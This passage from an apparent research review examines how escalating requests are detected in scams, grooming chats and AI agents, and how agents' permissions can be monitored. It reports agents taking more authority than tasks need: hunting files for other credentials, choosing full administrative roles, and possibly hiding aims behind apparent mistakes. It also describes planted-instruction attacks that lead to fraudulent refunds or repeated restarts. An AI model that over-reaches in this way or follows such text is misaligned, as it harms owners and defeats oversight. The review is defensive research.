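GPT-4o misclassified 20 first requests, all of them as further requests. The 93% in the next row is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o put at least 33 texts in the "further requests" stage, and only 13 of them belonged there.

These mistakes were almost unavoidable. One text describes a woman whose phone broke in the shower and who asked the writer to replace it. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether she had asked for anything before. Liu and colleagues expect the chatbot to do better in real use, where it can draw on earlier messages, but they tested it without that history. Many of the texts also described scams after the fact, sometimes in the words of a relative or friend of the victim, and none came from an honest relationship. The chatbot's accuracy on live conversations is therefore still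 unknown, even though it runs in a live messaging app.

Earlier messages do seem to help with a different kind of label, the type of scam a customer has encountered. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes software that follows customer-service conversations and usually identifies the right type within one or two turns of the first evidence. But it can't do this before the evidence appears, and a slow series of polite requests may provide none until late in the conversation.

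### Telling malicious conversations from harmless ones

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) simulated social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. They had one language model play a recruiter, a journalist or someone from a funding agency, and another play the target. In 900 conversations, the first model had a hidden malicious goal, such as obtaining financial details. In another 450 harmless conversations, it played the same roles without a malicious goal.

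Existing detectors classified between 52% and 68% of the test conversations correctly, while the team's own system, SE-OmniGuard, classified 81% correctly. SE-OmniGuard divides the work among several models, one of which looks for attempts to exploit the target's personality. It also has an advantage because it is given information about that personality.

Accuracy hides what kind of mistakes a detector makes. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of malicious conversations found. If half the test conversations were malicious, which fits the published scores closely, the two figures together imply roughly these results:

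| Detector | Accuracy | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o model, no examples | 58% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-4o model, two examples | 67% | 38% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, two examples | 58% | 89% | 73% |
| SE-OmniGuard | 81% | 82% | 19% |

The first and third detectors are equally accurate, but one misses most attacks and the other flags most harmless conversations. SE-OmniGuard is better than either, though it is only about four times as likely to raise an alarm in a malicious conversation as in a harmless one, compared with eight times in the invented example of an escalation alarm. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were malicious, about 0.4% of SE-OmniGuard's alarms would be correct.

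Slow attacks were the hardest to find. Attackers that failed often did so because they kept asking openly for the information, and detectors picked up the repetition. Detectors did worse when an attacker had gained the target's trust but had not yet obtained much, which is when an escalation detector would be most useful.

The harmless conversations may also have been too easy to recognize as harmless. A real recruiter asks for a CV, then references, and eventually bank details to pay a salary. A model playing a recruiter with nothing to obtain may be less likely to make such a series of requests, so the test may underestimate how many honest recruiters a detector would flag.

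Adnan and colleagues made their honest conversations harder to classify by including 76 that open like scams. Their system classified 97.8% of 278 conversations correctly, but it wrongly flagged 5 of those 76 (6.6%). With so few conversations of this kind, the true rate of wrong flags could be between about 3% and 15%.

### Grooming in chat logs

Adults who groom children online typically escalate their requests, beginning with ordinary personal questions, moving on to sexual topics and then trying to arrange a meeting. Several teams have tested early detection of grooming on the same collection of real chats.

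*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tests grooming-detection software on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones. The team trained the software on labels for individual messages and rewarded it for raising an alarm early, but only at a risky message. Personal questions did not count as risky, because people ask them in ordinary chats too. An older detector raised nearly half its alarms at messages unrelated to grooming, and another 29% during the exchange of personal details.

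By this strict standard, 47.5% of the new detector's alarms were correct, compared with 4.7% of the older one's, and both found nearly all the grooming chats. When the team cut the normal chats to ten for each grooming chat, the new detector's precision rose to 81.9% without any change to the detector.

These results look far better than those for social engineering. The published figures imply that the new detector flagged only about 56 of the 11,733 normal chats, or 0.5%. However, the grooming chats average 2,050 turns and the normal ones 36, partly because the normal chats are segments of longer conversations, split at long pauses or changes of topic. A program that simply flagged every chat longer than a few hundred messages might do well on this test.

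The difference in length also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. If the detector's false alarms were spread evenly over messages, about 24% of honest chats with 2,050 turns would trigger one. Old friends, couples, and people who talk to a companion chatbot every evening easily write that many messages.

Chehbouni and colleagues used the same collection to test whether software could learn from private chats without the chats leaving people's phones. Software trained this way flagged 3% of normal chats and found 85% of the grooming chats, while a version trained centrally flagged 7% and found 95%. When the team raised the thresholds until each version flagged only 1% of normal chats, the first found 78% of the grooming chats and the second found 83%.

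The team expects most false alarms to come from intimate or sexual conversations between adults, and worries that the software could lead to accusations against innocent people such as sex workers. It also points out that the grooming chats are not typical, because the "children" were adult volunteers who often tried to get the offender to be explicit or arrange a meeting. The escalation may therefore be faster and plainer than in real cases. Most of the normal chats were between strangers in chatrooms, and few were between friends or family.

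### How often honest persuaders start small

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence in *Persuasion for Good* on how honest people ask for things. They paired online workers for 1,017 text chats in which one tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the chats for ten strategies, including the foot-in-the-door.

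The technique was found in 134 of 4,313 sentences, or 3.1%. At most 45% of the chats used it, and only if each of those sentences came from a different chat. The persuaders had received strategy tips with sample sentences, so they may have used the technique more than they otherwise would have.

The label also covers more than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues define the technique in the usual way, but most of their example sentences make a single request look small, by saying that even a little helps or that a dollar a day can feed a child for a month. They gave requests to donate more a separate label, which they did not count as a strategy. The 3.1% therefore doesn't measure how often requests grew.

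Software also had trouble with the labels. The team's best classifier chose the right label for 74.8% of sentences, but its average F1 score across the labels, which counts rare ones as heavily as common ones, was only 59.6%. It sometimes mistook the foot-in-the-door for a logical appeal, which is understandable because a sentence claiming that five cents can help save a child's life is arguably both.

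*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used language models to relabel all 1,017 chats with 41 strategies. The main model found the foot-in-the-door in 45 of 10,600 turns (0.4%) and the door-in-the-face in 17, so at most 4% of the chats contained a foot-in-the-door. People had assigned that label about ten times as often per chat.

Part of the gap arises because the model could give each turn only one label, even if the turn contained several sentences. The labels are also unreliable. Three language models chose the same strategy for only 34% of turns, although an expert who reviewed 100 of the main model's labels accepted 84. The invented example assumed that requests escalate in 10% of honest conversations, but the two studies could support a rate of up to 4% or up to 45%, depending on who applies the label and how.

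A broader label, for appeals to commitment and consistency, allows a rough comparison with scammers. A language model found such appeals in 11.5% of scams in the Chatterbox conversations. The donation rates that Petrova and colleagues report imply that a similar label applied to about a fifth of the charity chats. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because different models did the labelling with different definitions, and many of the scams ended before the scammer asked for money. But they don't suggest that such appeals are more common among scammers than among people raising money for children.

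### What an adequate test would need

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to a fair comparison. It uses 20 online rental scenarios, each with five versions. One version is legitimate. In the other four, the contact lies about who they are, has no control over the property, offers too little proof, or directs the renter to an unauthorised place to pay or send documents. Each version has three wordings, from openly suspicious to reassuring, which makes 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones.

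Five language models followed the conversations as they unfolded and chose at up to five points whether to continue, verify, warn or stop. The share of scams in which they intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%. Llama 3.1 8B raised false alarms in 19 of the 60 legitimate conversations, and Qwen2.5 7B raised none. The absence of false alarms is little evidence by itself that a model works well, because a model that never intervenes will also raise none.

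As with genuine and fake support calls, honest and dishonest landlords in this test can ask for much the same things, such as documents, an application fee and a deposit. They differ in whether they have the right to let the property and where the money goes.

Xu and colleagues varied the wording, not the order of the requests. Varying the order instead would turn their design into a test of escalation. Each scenario would need four versions, all of the same length and with the same requests:

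| | Requests grow over the conversation | All requests come at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Honest landlord | Proof of identity, then a £50 fee, then a £600 deposit | The same three requests in the first message |
| Fraudster | Proof of identity, then a £50 fee, then a £600 deposit | The same three requests in the first message |

Comparing the columns would show whether the software responds to escalation, because nothing else differs between them. Comparing the rows would show whether it distinguishes an honest landlord from a fraudster who asks for the same things in the same order. If it gives a high score to both versions in which the requests grow, it has detected escalation but not manipulation. Researchers could add a version in which the landlord lists every cost at the start and collects the payments later, to see whether the software scores escalation differently when it is disclosed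 in advance.

Matching the length matters because the scam reports include a turn counter and the grooming chats are very long. Researchers should also report how well simple rules, such as counting turns or flagging the first mention of money, do on the same conversations. There is little reason to use a detector that cannot beat these rules.

The test would need far more than 60 honest conversations. In the invented example, at least half of all alarms would be correct only if fewer than about 0.08% of honest conversations triggered one. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would need about 3,750 honest conversations with no false alarms. Some of these conversations should run for thousands of messages, since people may talk to a companion chatbot for months.

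The share of honest conversations that escalate would still have to come from real traffic, such as the records of letting agents and clinics.

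## How AI agents ask for permissions and resources

The studies of conversations don't establish how often honest people's requests grow. One reason to expect AI agents' requests to grow is that security guidance recommends giving an agent little access at first and letting it ask for more as its work requires. But an agent can also gain a dangerous amount of authority through requests that each look reasonable.

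### Where an agent's authority comes from

Someone usually gives an agent credentials, such as passwords and access keys, before it starts work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes agents that act on behalf of a user, with some or all of that user's access, and agents that have their own identity, much as an employee has a staff account. A permission covers one operation on one resource, such as writing to a folder. An agent's accumulated authority is everything its permissions let it do at a given moment, including what it can do indirectly through another program's credentials.

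Some agents receive broad access at the outset. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents. OpenClaw needs access to a user's local files, account credentials and keys to paid services. Agents of this kind can also extend themselves by installing "skills" (instructions that sometimes come with programs) from marketplaces that offer more than a million. An agent may therefore become more powerful without asking its owner for another permission.

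Other agents ask for permission as they work. A coding agent, for example, may show the user a command and wait for approval before running it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that asking for everything at installation, as some older software does, suits agents badly because it assumes the developer knows in advance what the program will need. An agent's needs depend on the task and on what it finds along the way. Asking each time avoids this problem but interrupts the user constantly.

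Agents may also ask for money or computing time, which they use up, while a permission can outlast the job it was granted for. An agent that received a server key in March for a one-day job may still be able to use it in December. To judge a series of requests, an owner can add up the payments but has to check which permissions the agent still holds.

An agent that delegates work to helper agents may need access for them too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the main agent's instructions look like the user's to a helper, so a job the user never requested can appear fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks each job in Claude Code, its coding agent, when the main agent hands it over. A monitor that followed each helper separately could also miss a series of requests spread among several of them.

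### Why honest agents ask for more over time

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that the access an agent should have under least privilege changes with what the agent is trying to do and how.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that works on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. The assistant needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one project. Its next task, fixing a faulty build, requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another project.

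The assistant's requests would grow from task to task if its owner followed least privilege. It would make no requests if the owner handed over the broad token, even though it would then have far more power from the start.

Developers of ordinary apps have followed similar advice for years. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with Google" buttons, lets a user give an app limited access to an account. Google's *Best Practices* for OAuth recommends incremental authorisation, which means asking for the smallest possible access, and only when the user chooses a feature that needs it. Google's *Requesting additional permissions* describes an app that asks for basic information at sign-in, then for access to Google Drive when the user is ready to save a first music playlist. Google's *best practices* for Android apps also advise requesting a permission when the app needs it rather than at startup.

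*OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2019), a draft standard that has since expired, gives the main reason for apps to request permissions in stages. An app that asks at the start for everything it might ever need can end up with too much access. Government bodies in Singapore and China now also recommend giving AI agents only the access they need, a principle known as least privilege.

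The advice to follow least privilege weakens escalation as a warning sign. If honest agents escalated their requests as often as manipulative ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and an alarm based on escalation would provide no information. A manipulative agent could also avoid the alarm by asking for everything on the first day.

The number of requests also depends on the platform. Google's *Permissions on Android* explains that Android groups closely related permissions, such as sending and receiving text messages, into a single prompt to reduce interruptions. The same agent could therefore appear to escalate on a platform that asks about each permission separately but not on one that groups them.

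### How reasonable steps add up

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its bills. In March, the agent asks to read the mailbox where invoices arrive, so that it can list what is due. In April, it asks to edit the supplier records because several suppliers have moved. In May, it asks to prepare payments for a manager to approve. In June, when the manager is about to go on holiday, it asks to approve payments under £500 itself.

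A manager could sensibly agree to each request. By July, however, anyone who emails the firm an invoice can put text in front of an agent that can change a supplier's bank details and send money to the new account. None of the four permissions would allow this on its own.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, uses the term capability creep for cases where an agent accumulates, over a series of steps, more permissions or access than any individual task requires. Chu also defines semantic privilege escalation, in which the owner has authorised each action but their combined effect goes beyond what the owner meant to authorise. This does not require exploiting a software flaw, so a system that checks each action separately does not detect it.

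Chu treats capability creep as a type of attack, but the firm's agent acquired its powers without an attacker. The definition of semantic privilege escalation is also hard to apply, because it depends on what the owner intended. The manager may never have considered whether one agent should both edit supplier records and pay suppliers. In that case, a monitor could list everything the agent can do but would have no decision to compare the list with.

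*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses two kinds of power. An agent may lack access to sensitive data but be able to approve someone else's access, which Parisel calls gatekeeping. An agent may also achieve things its own permissions don't allow by influencing other agents, for example by sending them messages or writing to files they read. Parisel proposes "least autonomy", under which reviewers consider what an agent's permissions make possible in combination with those of the agents it can influence.

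The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. A reviewer who checks n permissions separately makes n decisions, but those permissions can be paired in n(n − 1)/2 ways. The firm's four permissions form 6 pairs, and the assistant's 40 GitHub tools form 780.

To decide which combinations deserve attention, Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with divisions and departments as branches. The distance between actions on two different resources is F × 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that reflects the actions' sensitivity. If F stays the same, the distance quadruples for each level up the tree that the branches meet. In the paper's invented company, the branches for finance and engineering meet one level below the top, so two highly sensitive actions in those departments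 are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. Two equally sensitive actions whose branches meet only at the top are about 0.88 apart.

The firm's agent would probably score low on this measure because all its powers lie within finance. Parisel addresses this with a separate check that reports any agent that can approve its own access. The method also counts everything connected agents could do, whether or not they would ever do it, so it could flag many harmless arrangements.

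Authority also builds up because people rarely take it back. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "privilege ratchet" in agents that develop new tools for themselves. These agents seldom remove tools, so any excessive access they start with persists and can grow. The problem is older than AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that cloud computing accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

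### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent can use more authority than a task needs without asking if its owner has already given it access to powerful tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They gave eleven AI models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could each do the job, three narrow and three more powerful. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that can also open emails and files. The first attempt with each narrow tool failed because of a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second attempt would have worked.

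Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks before trying all the narrow ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. These rates exclude cases in which an agent tried each narrow tool once and then switched to a powerful one, even though retrying a narrow tool could have worked.

Temporary errors that the researchers introduced made the problem worse. They led GPT-5.2 to turn to a powerful tool too early in 53 tasks. It did so immediately in 5 of them, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If each tool had required the owner's approval, most of these cases would have looked like escalating requests, though the errors can explain them without a hidden aim.

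*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks, with and without labels showing how powerful each tool was. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools did this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, and were rated 3 or 4 out of 10 for privilege. The other three were rated 8 or 9, including one that bypassed the checks by writing directly to the employee database.

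The privilege labels reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model with the largest drop. Labels in the same format that gave response times did not have this effect. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the agent had tried all the narrow ones. They worked better when combined with an instruction to follow least privilege. In the best case, this combination raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

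This is some evidence that the agents had overlooked the difference in power between the tools rather than sought more power. An agent that wanted power for its own sake could have used the labels to find the most powerful tools. But it might also have avoided those tools because it suspected a test, so the result doesn't rule out a hidden aim. Both teams used models older than the best ones of late 2026 and measured which tools agents used, not which permissions they requested.

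### How owners respond to requests

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that they accepted 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the August article provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with the automated check. Even so, 13.6% is a low rate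 for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A large request at the end of a long series may therefore succeed because the owner has stopped reading, whether or not the earlier requests were smaller. The experiment didn't test the effect of escalation, which would require comparing series of growing requests with equally long series of same-sized requests. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful than the others from the start.

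Claude Code users are more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, and reject 39% of them. Some probably dislike the proposed design rather than the access it requires, but a plan at least shows them where a series of requests is heading, which a user who sees only the next command has to guess.

Earlier approvals can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had already consented to. In some cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Self-perception cannot explain this error, because the software has no self-image to maintain.

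Many users bypass some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A monitor that counted requests would find little escalation in those sessions because the agent did not have to ask.

Wu and colleagues asked 205 participants to imagine training a personal assistant to share their data in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Fewer said they would let the assistant apply their permissions automatically if it made mistakes. Many also struggled to choose suitable permissions, giving too much access or too little.

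People made these decisions about imagined situations, so they might behave differently during real work. But tying an agent's access to its track record is sensible, and it is one way an honest series of requests can grow. It also gives an agent that wants more access a reason to hide its errors.

### Four causes of growing requests

An agent's requests can escalate for at least four reasons: the task grows, the agent planned poorly, an outsider planted instructions, or the agent has an aim of its own. The table shows how each could lead to larger requests and what evidence would point to it.

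| Cause | Why the requests grow | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing task | The work reveals a need that nobody foresaw | The log shows a new fact before the request, and the agent uses the access for the task |
| Poor planning | The agent overlooks a need or reaches for a powerful tool after an error | Narrower access would have been enough, or the need was clear from the start |
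| Planted instructions | Text in a file, email or web page redirects the agent | The requests change after the agent reads the text, and return to normal without it |
| An aim of the agent's own | The agent wants access for something other than the task | The agent uses extra access for the same unrelated purpose in several tasks |

Anthropic lists similar reasons why agents take dangerous actions. The first two, excessive eagerness to help and honest mistakes, both fall under poor planning here. In one incident, an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching files and settings for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, described in the August article, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing information but chose a role with full administrative control, which the automated check blocked.

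Anthropic attributes incidents like the credential search to overeagerness, which it also documented in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's testing. In March 2026, the company wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. However, Anthropic was judging its own models, and an agent with a hidden aim would have reason to make its actions look like mistakes.

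The request for an administrator's key in the opening example could have any of the four causes. The programmer can first check whether the database exists and whether the failing test depends on it. If both are true, the task has grown, but it may still not require an administrator's key, so the programmer could offer access to that database alone. An honest agent should be able to continue with that access, even if it had planned badly. An agent that declines a sufficient alternative, or soon asks for the same key with a different reason, deserves closer attention. Google sets a useful standard for apps, which may repeat a refused request only after the user has clearly shown that they intend to use the feature that needs the permission.

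Investigators can test for planted instructions by running the task again without the suspicious file or web page. They should run both versions several times, because an agent may behave differently on each attempt. A log of where each new goal came from would also help. Zheng and colleagues note that a user's request and the text of a document reach an agent's planning through the same channel, although they deserve different levels of trust.

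The effect of planted text can take weeks to appear. In a scenario by Chu, a customer sends a help-desk agent a receipt with tiny hidden text that tells the agent to remember to approve that customer's refunds above $500 without verification. Six weeks later, the agent approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs of both sessions look routine, so an investigator would also have to examine the agent's memory.

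Poor planning is the hardest cause to distinguish from an aim of the agent's own, because both can give the agent more access than it needs across many unrelated tasks. How the agent later uses that access is better evidence of which one is responsible. A careless agent will probably leave the extra permissions unused or apply them to the task. An agent with another aim might copy files to the same outside server during several jobs. If it waits months before doing so, the evidence will come too late to prevent the harm.

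An agent can be manipulating its owner only if it has an aim of its own and misleads them. It would be doing so if it claimed that the test required an administrator's key while knowing that narrower access would do. If it says openly that it wants the key for a purpose unrelated to the test, the owner can consider that reason and refuse. If it finds a key and uses it without asking, it exceeds its authority but does not influence the owner's decision. If an outsider has planted instructions for the agent, the outsider is the manipulator and may use the agent to deceive the owner.

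The owner therefore needs a description of the request that does not depend on the agent's account. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a prompt state the actual effect of an action, such as sending a particular email and attachment to named recipients, instead of asking "continue?". For the administrator's key, the prompt could state that the key would let the agent read, change and delete everything on the company's servers, and that the failing test uses one database.

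## Ways to monitor an agent's accumulated requests

A monitor can follow an agent's requests over hours or months and track at least four things: whether the requests grow, how many there are, whether each fits the task, and how much authority the agent has accumulated. The same requests can look worrying on one measure but not on another. The coding agent in the opening example made only three requests, but they grew steeply, ending with one for the administrator's key. Whether that key fitted the task depends on what the failing test needed.

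*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes treating growth in an agent's tool privileges and access to resources as a warning sign, although its tests used conversations. Growth is easy to measure once someone has ranked the permissions, but tracking it doesn't detect harm that builds up from repeated requests at the same level. In an example from *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), text planted in a log leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted and needs no more access than the last, but together they keep the service offline.

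Counting requests would catch the restarts. Two widely used coding agents already have limits based on counts, but they count refusals by an automated check, not requests. Anthropic returns Claude Code to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

Counting refusals is better than counting requests because honest agents should get few refusals. In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If errors were independent, the chance that the next three harmless actions would all be blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. Real errors probably cluster, since an agent that is wrongly blocked may try something similar next. Even so, a wrongly blocked agent usually needs only one retry, because it can look for another way to do the job before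 it reaches the limit.

### Adding up evidence across requests

One request that doesn't fit the task is weak evidence that something is wrong, and so is a second one a week later. Several in quick succession are stronger evidence. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, turns this intuition into a running score. The monitor adds the natural logarithm of each request's likelihood ratio, which here compares suspect agents with normal ones. It resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

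new total = max(0, old total + ln(likelihood ratio))

Suppose that 10% of a normal agent's requests are off-task, compared with 40% of a suspect agent's. (These figures are invented.) An off-task request is then four times as common in the suspect agent, and ln 4 is 1.39. On-task requests make up 60% of the suspect agent's requests and 90% of the normal agent's, a ratio of two-thirds, so each one subtracts 0.41. With a threshold of 4, three off-task requests in a row raise an alarm, because they add up to 4.16. A mixed series can do so too:

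| Request | Fits the task? | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | No | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 4 | No | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 5 | No | +1.39 | 3.75 |
| 6 | Yes | −0.41 | 3.35 |
| 7 | No | +1.39 | 4.73 (alarm) |

The first request leaves the total at zero, which is its minimum, so earlier good behaviour can't offset later off-task requests. Without this floor, a normal agent's total would fall by about 0.23 per request, reaching roughly −23 after 100 requests. If someone then planted instructions in a file the agent read, the alarm would sound only after about 20 off-task requests in a row.

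A lower threshold catches a suspect agent sooner but causes more false alarms. In this example, the suspect agent triggers the alarm after about 12 requests on average, and the normal agent triggers a false alarm about once every 450 requests. Lowering the threshold to 2.7, so that two off-task requests in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, cuts the average delay to about 7 requests but increases false alarms to about one every 90 requests. For an agent that makes 30 requests a day, false alarms would go from about one every two weeks to one every three days.

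Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this simple rule is a good choice because essentially no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay for the same rate of false alarms, provided that observations are independent and both sets of probabilities are known. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, gives a threshold of ln γ as enough to keep the average time to a false alarm at γ observations or more. A threshold of 4 therefore guarantees an average of at least about 55 requests before a false alarm, and the average in the example is much longer.

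An agent's requests are rarely independent. If a service goes down, an honest agent may try several other routes within a minute, and a monitor that treats each request as independent will count one problem as three or four pieces of evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor of deployed models may need to estimate how likely each observation is given what came before. For permission requests, this could mean giving less weight to an off-task request that directly follows an error.

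The probabilities also have to come from the agent being monitored. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used cumulative-sum alarms to look for failures such as endless loops and drifting goals in 2,823 agent runs. A monitor calibrated on one language model raised false alarms in 75% of another model's healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, its AUC was 88.5%. An owner who switches models may have to measure normal behaviour again.

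Dubey's results also show the danger of delay. In an outside collection of 1,882 runs, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble, and the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. On another benchmark, it caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used too much privilege. Dubey tracked features of each step, such as its wording and tool use, rather than permission requests, so these rates may not carry over. But a rule that flags an agent only after a dozen requests cannot protect an owner if the agent needs only one, such as a request for an administrator's key.

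### Deciding whether a request fits the task

The cumulative-sum rule assumes that someone can tell on-task requests from off-task ones. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition. An agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action outside the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's query. This set includes the details of each action and any messages to other agents.

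Privilege escalation in this sense is different from escalating requests. An agent can ask to read a folder and then to write to it without escalating its privileges, if the job needs both. Opening a single unnecessary file counts as privilege escalation, even if the agent never asks for anything larger. The definition doesn't mention motives, so it covers careless agents as well as those with a hidden aim.

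Ji and colleagues concede that the minimal set is "oracle-defined" and often unknown in advance. A programmer can usually say afterwards which files a repair needed, but the monitor has to decide on each request while the agent waits.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that estimates, before an agent starts a task, which permissions the task requires. The software combines three controls. First, each department has a fixed limit on the permissions its agents may hold. Second, a small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Third, rules based on company policy forbid certain pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests, except in departments whose work requires both.

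The test used 100 tasks from an invented company. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and measured how much of the total weight each control removed from an agent that held all 15. The department limits removed 27.9%. Adding the language model raised this to 84.4%. The forbidden pairs removed nothing more, because the model's predictions never contained one.

The 84.4% makes the system look more useful than it is, since the score also rises when the system removes permissions that the task needs. Software that granted nothing would score 100%. With the department limits and the model combined, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that the software would be ready for use if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a necessary permission and its average precision was at least 90%. None of the settings met both conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a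 larger general model, only 11% of tasks lacked a necessary permission, but the model granted more unnecessary ones.

These errors matter for a monitor that treats every request outside the predicted set as off-task, because an honest agent in this test would have had to make such a request in at least 23% of tasks. These requests would still help detect manipulative or hijacked agents if such agents made them much more often, but Noyan tested only legitimate tasks, so how often they do is unknown.

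Du and colleagues tested their system, RATION, against planted instructions. Before each task, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend. It also selects tools that similar tasks used in the past. During the task, ordinary software blocks any action that breaks these limits. It also counts the agent's total actions, the actions that change something, and the amount of text processed. Each count has a threshold that 95% of similar harmless runs stayed below. If a count exceeds its threshold, the software holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half.

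On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. Agents completed about as many of the users' tasks as before. On AgentDyn, another of the benchmarks, the team switched the controls on one after another:

| Controls in force | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
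| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus list of usual tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus usual counts | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection came from limits implied by the user's own request. Some of these limits are totals, such as a maximum of three emails, so checking whether requests fit the task partly overlaps with counting them. Checking against the usual counts stopped a few more attacks on AgentDyn, though it may have interfered somewhat with the users' tasks. It stopped no more attacks in the part of DTap where the team repeated this test. But this check came last, when few attacks were left to stop, so it might stop more on its own than the table shows.

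RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one scenario, an agent requested a web page that didn't exist. Agents responded unsafely in 83% of runs without RATION, for example by probing addresses the user hadn't mentioned, and in none of the runs with it. A monitor based on fit can therefore be useful even when it cannot distinguish an overeager agent from a hijacked one.

### Charging for the authority an agent holds

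Checking the fit of each request separately can miss cases like the firm's bill-paying agent, whose four permissions were each reasonable but dangerous in combination. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a design that measures an agent's combined authority directly. They call it elastic least privilege because the agent's authority expands when a task needs more and then returns to its usual level.

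The owner and the organisation first set three boundaries. The baseline is the small amount of authority that the agent always holds. The envelope is the most authority it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy. The ceiling is the set of operations and combinations that it must never hold. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing things. With all three, an agent could read a stranger's instructions, collect private files and publish them.

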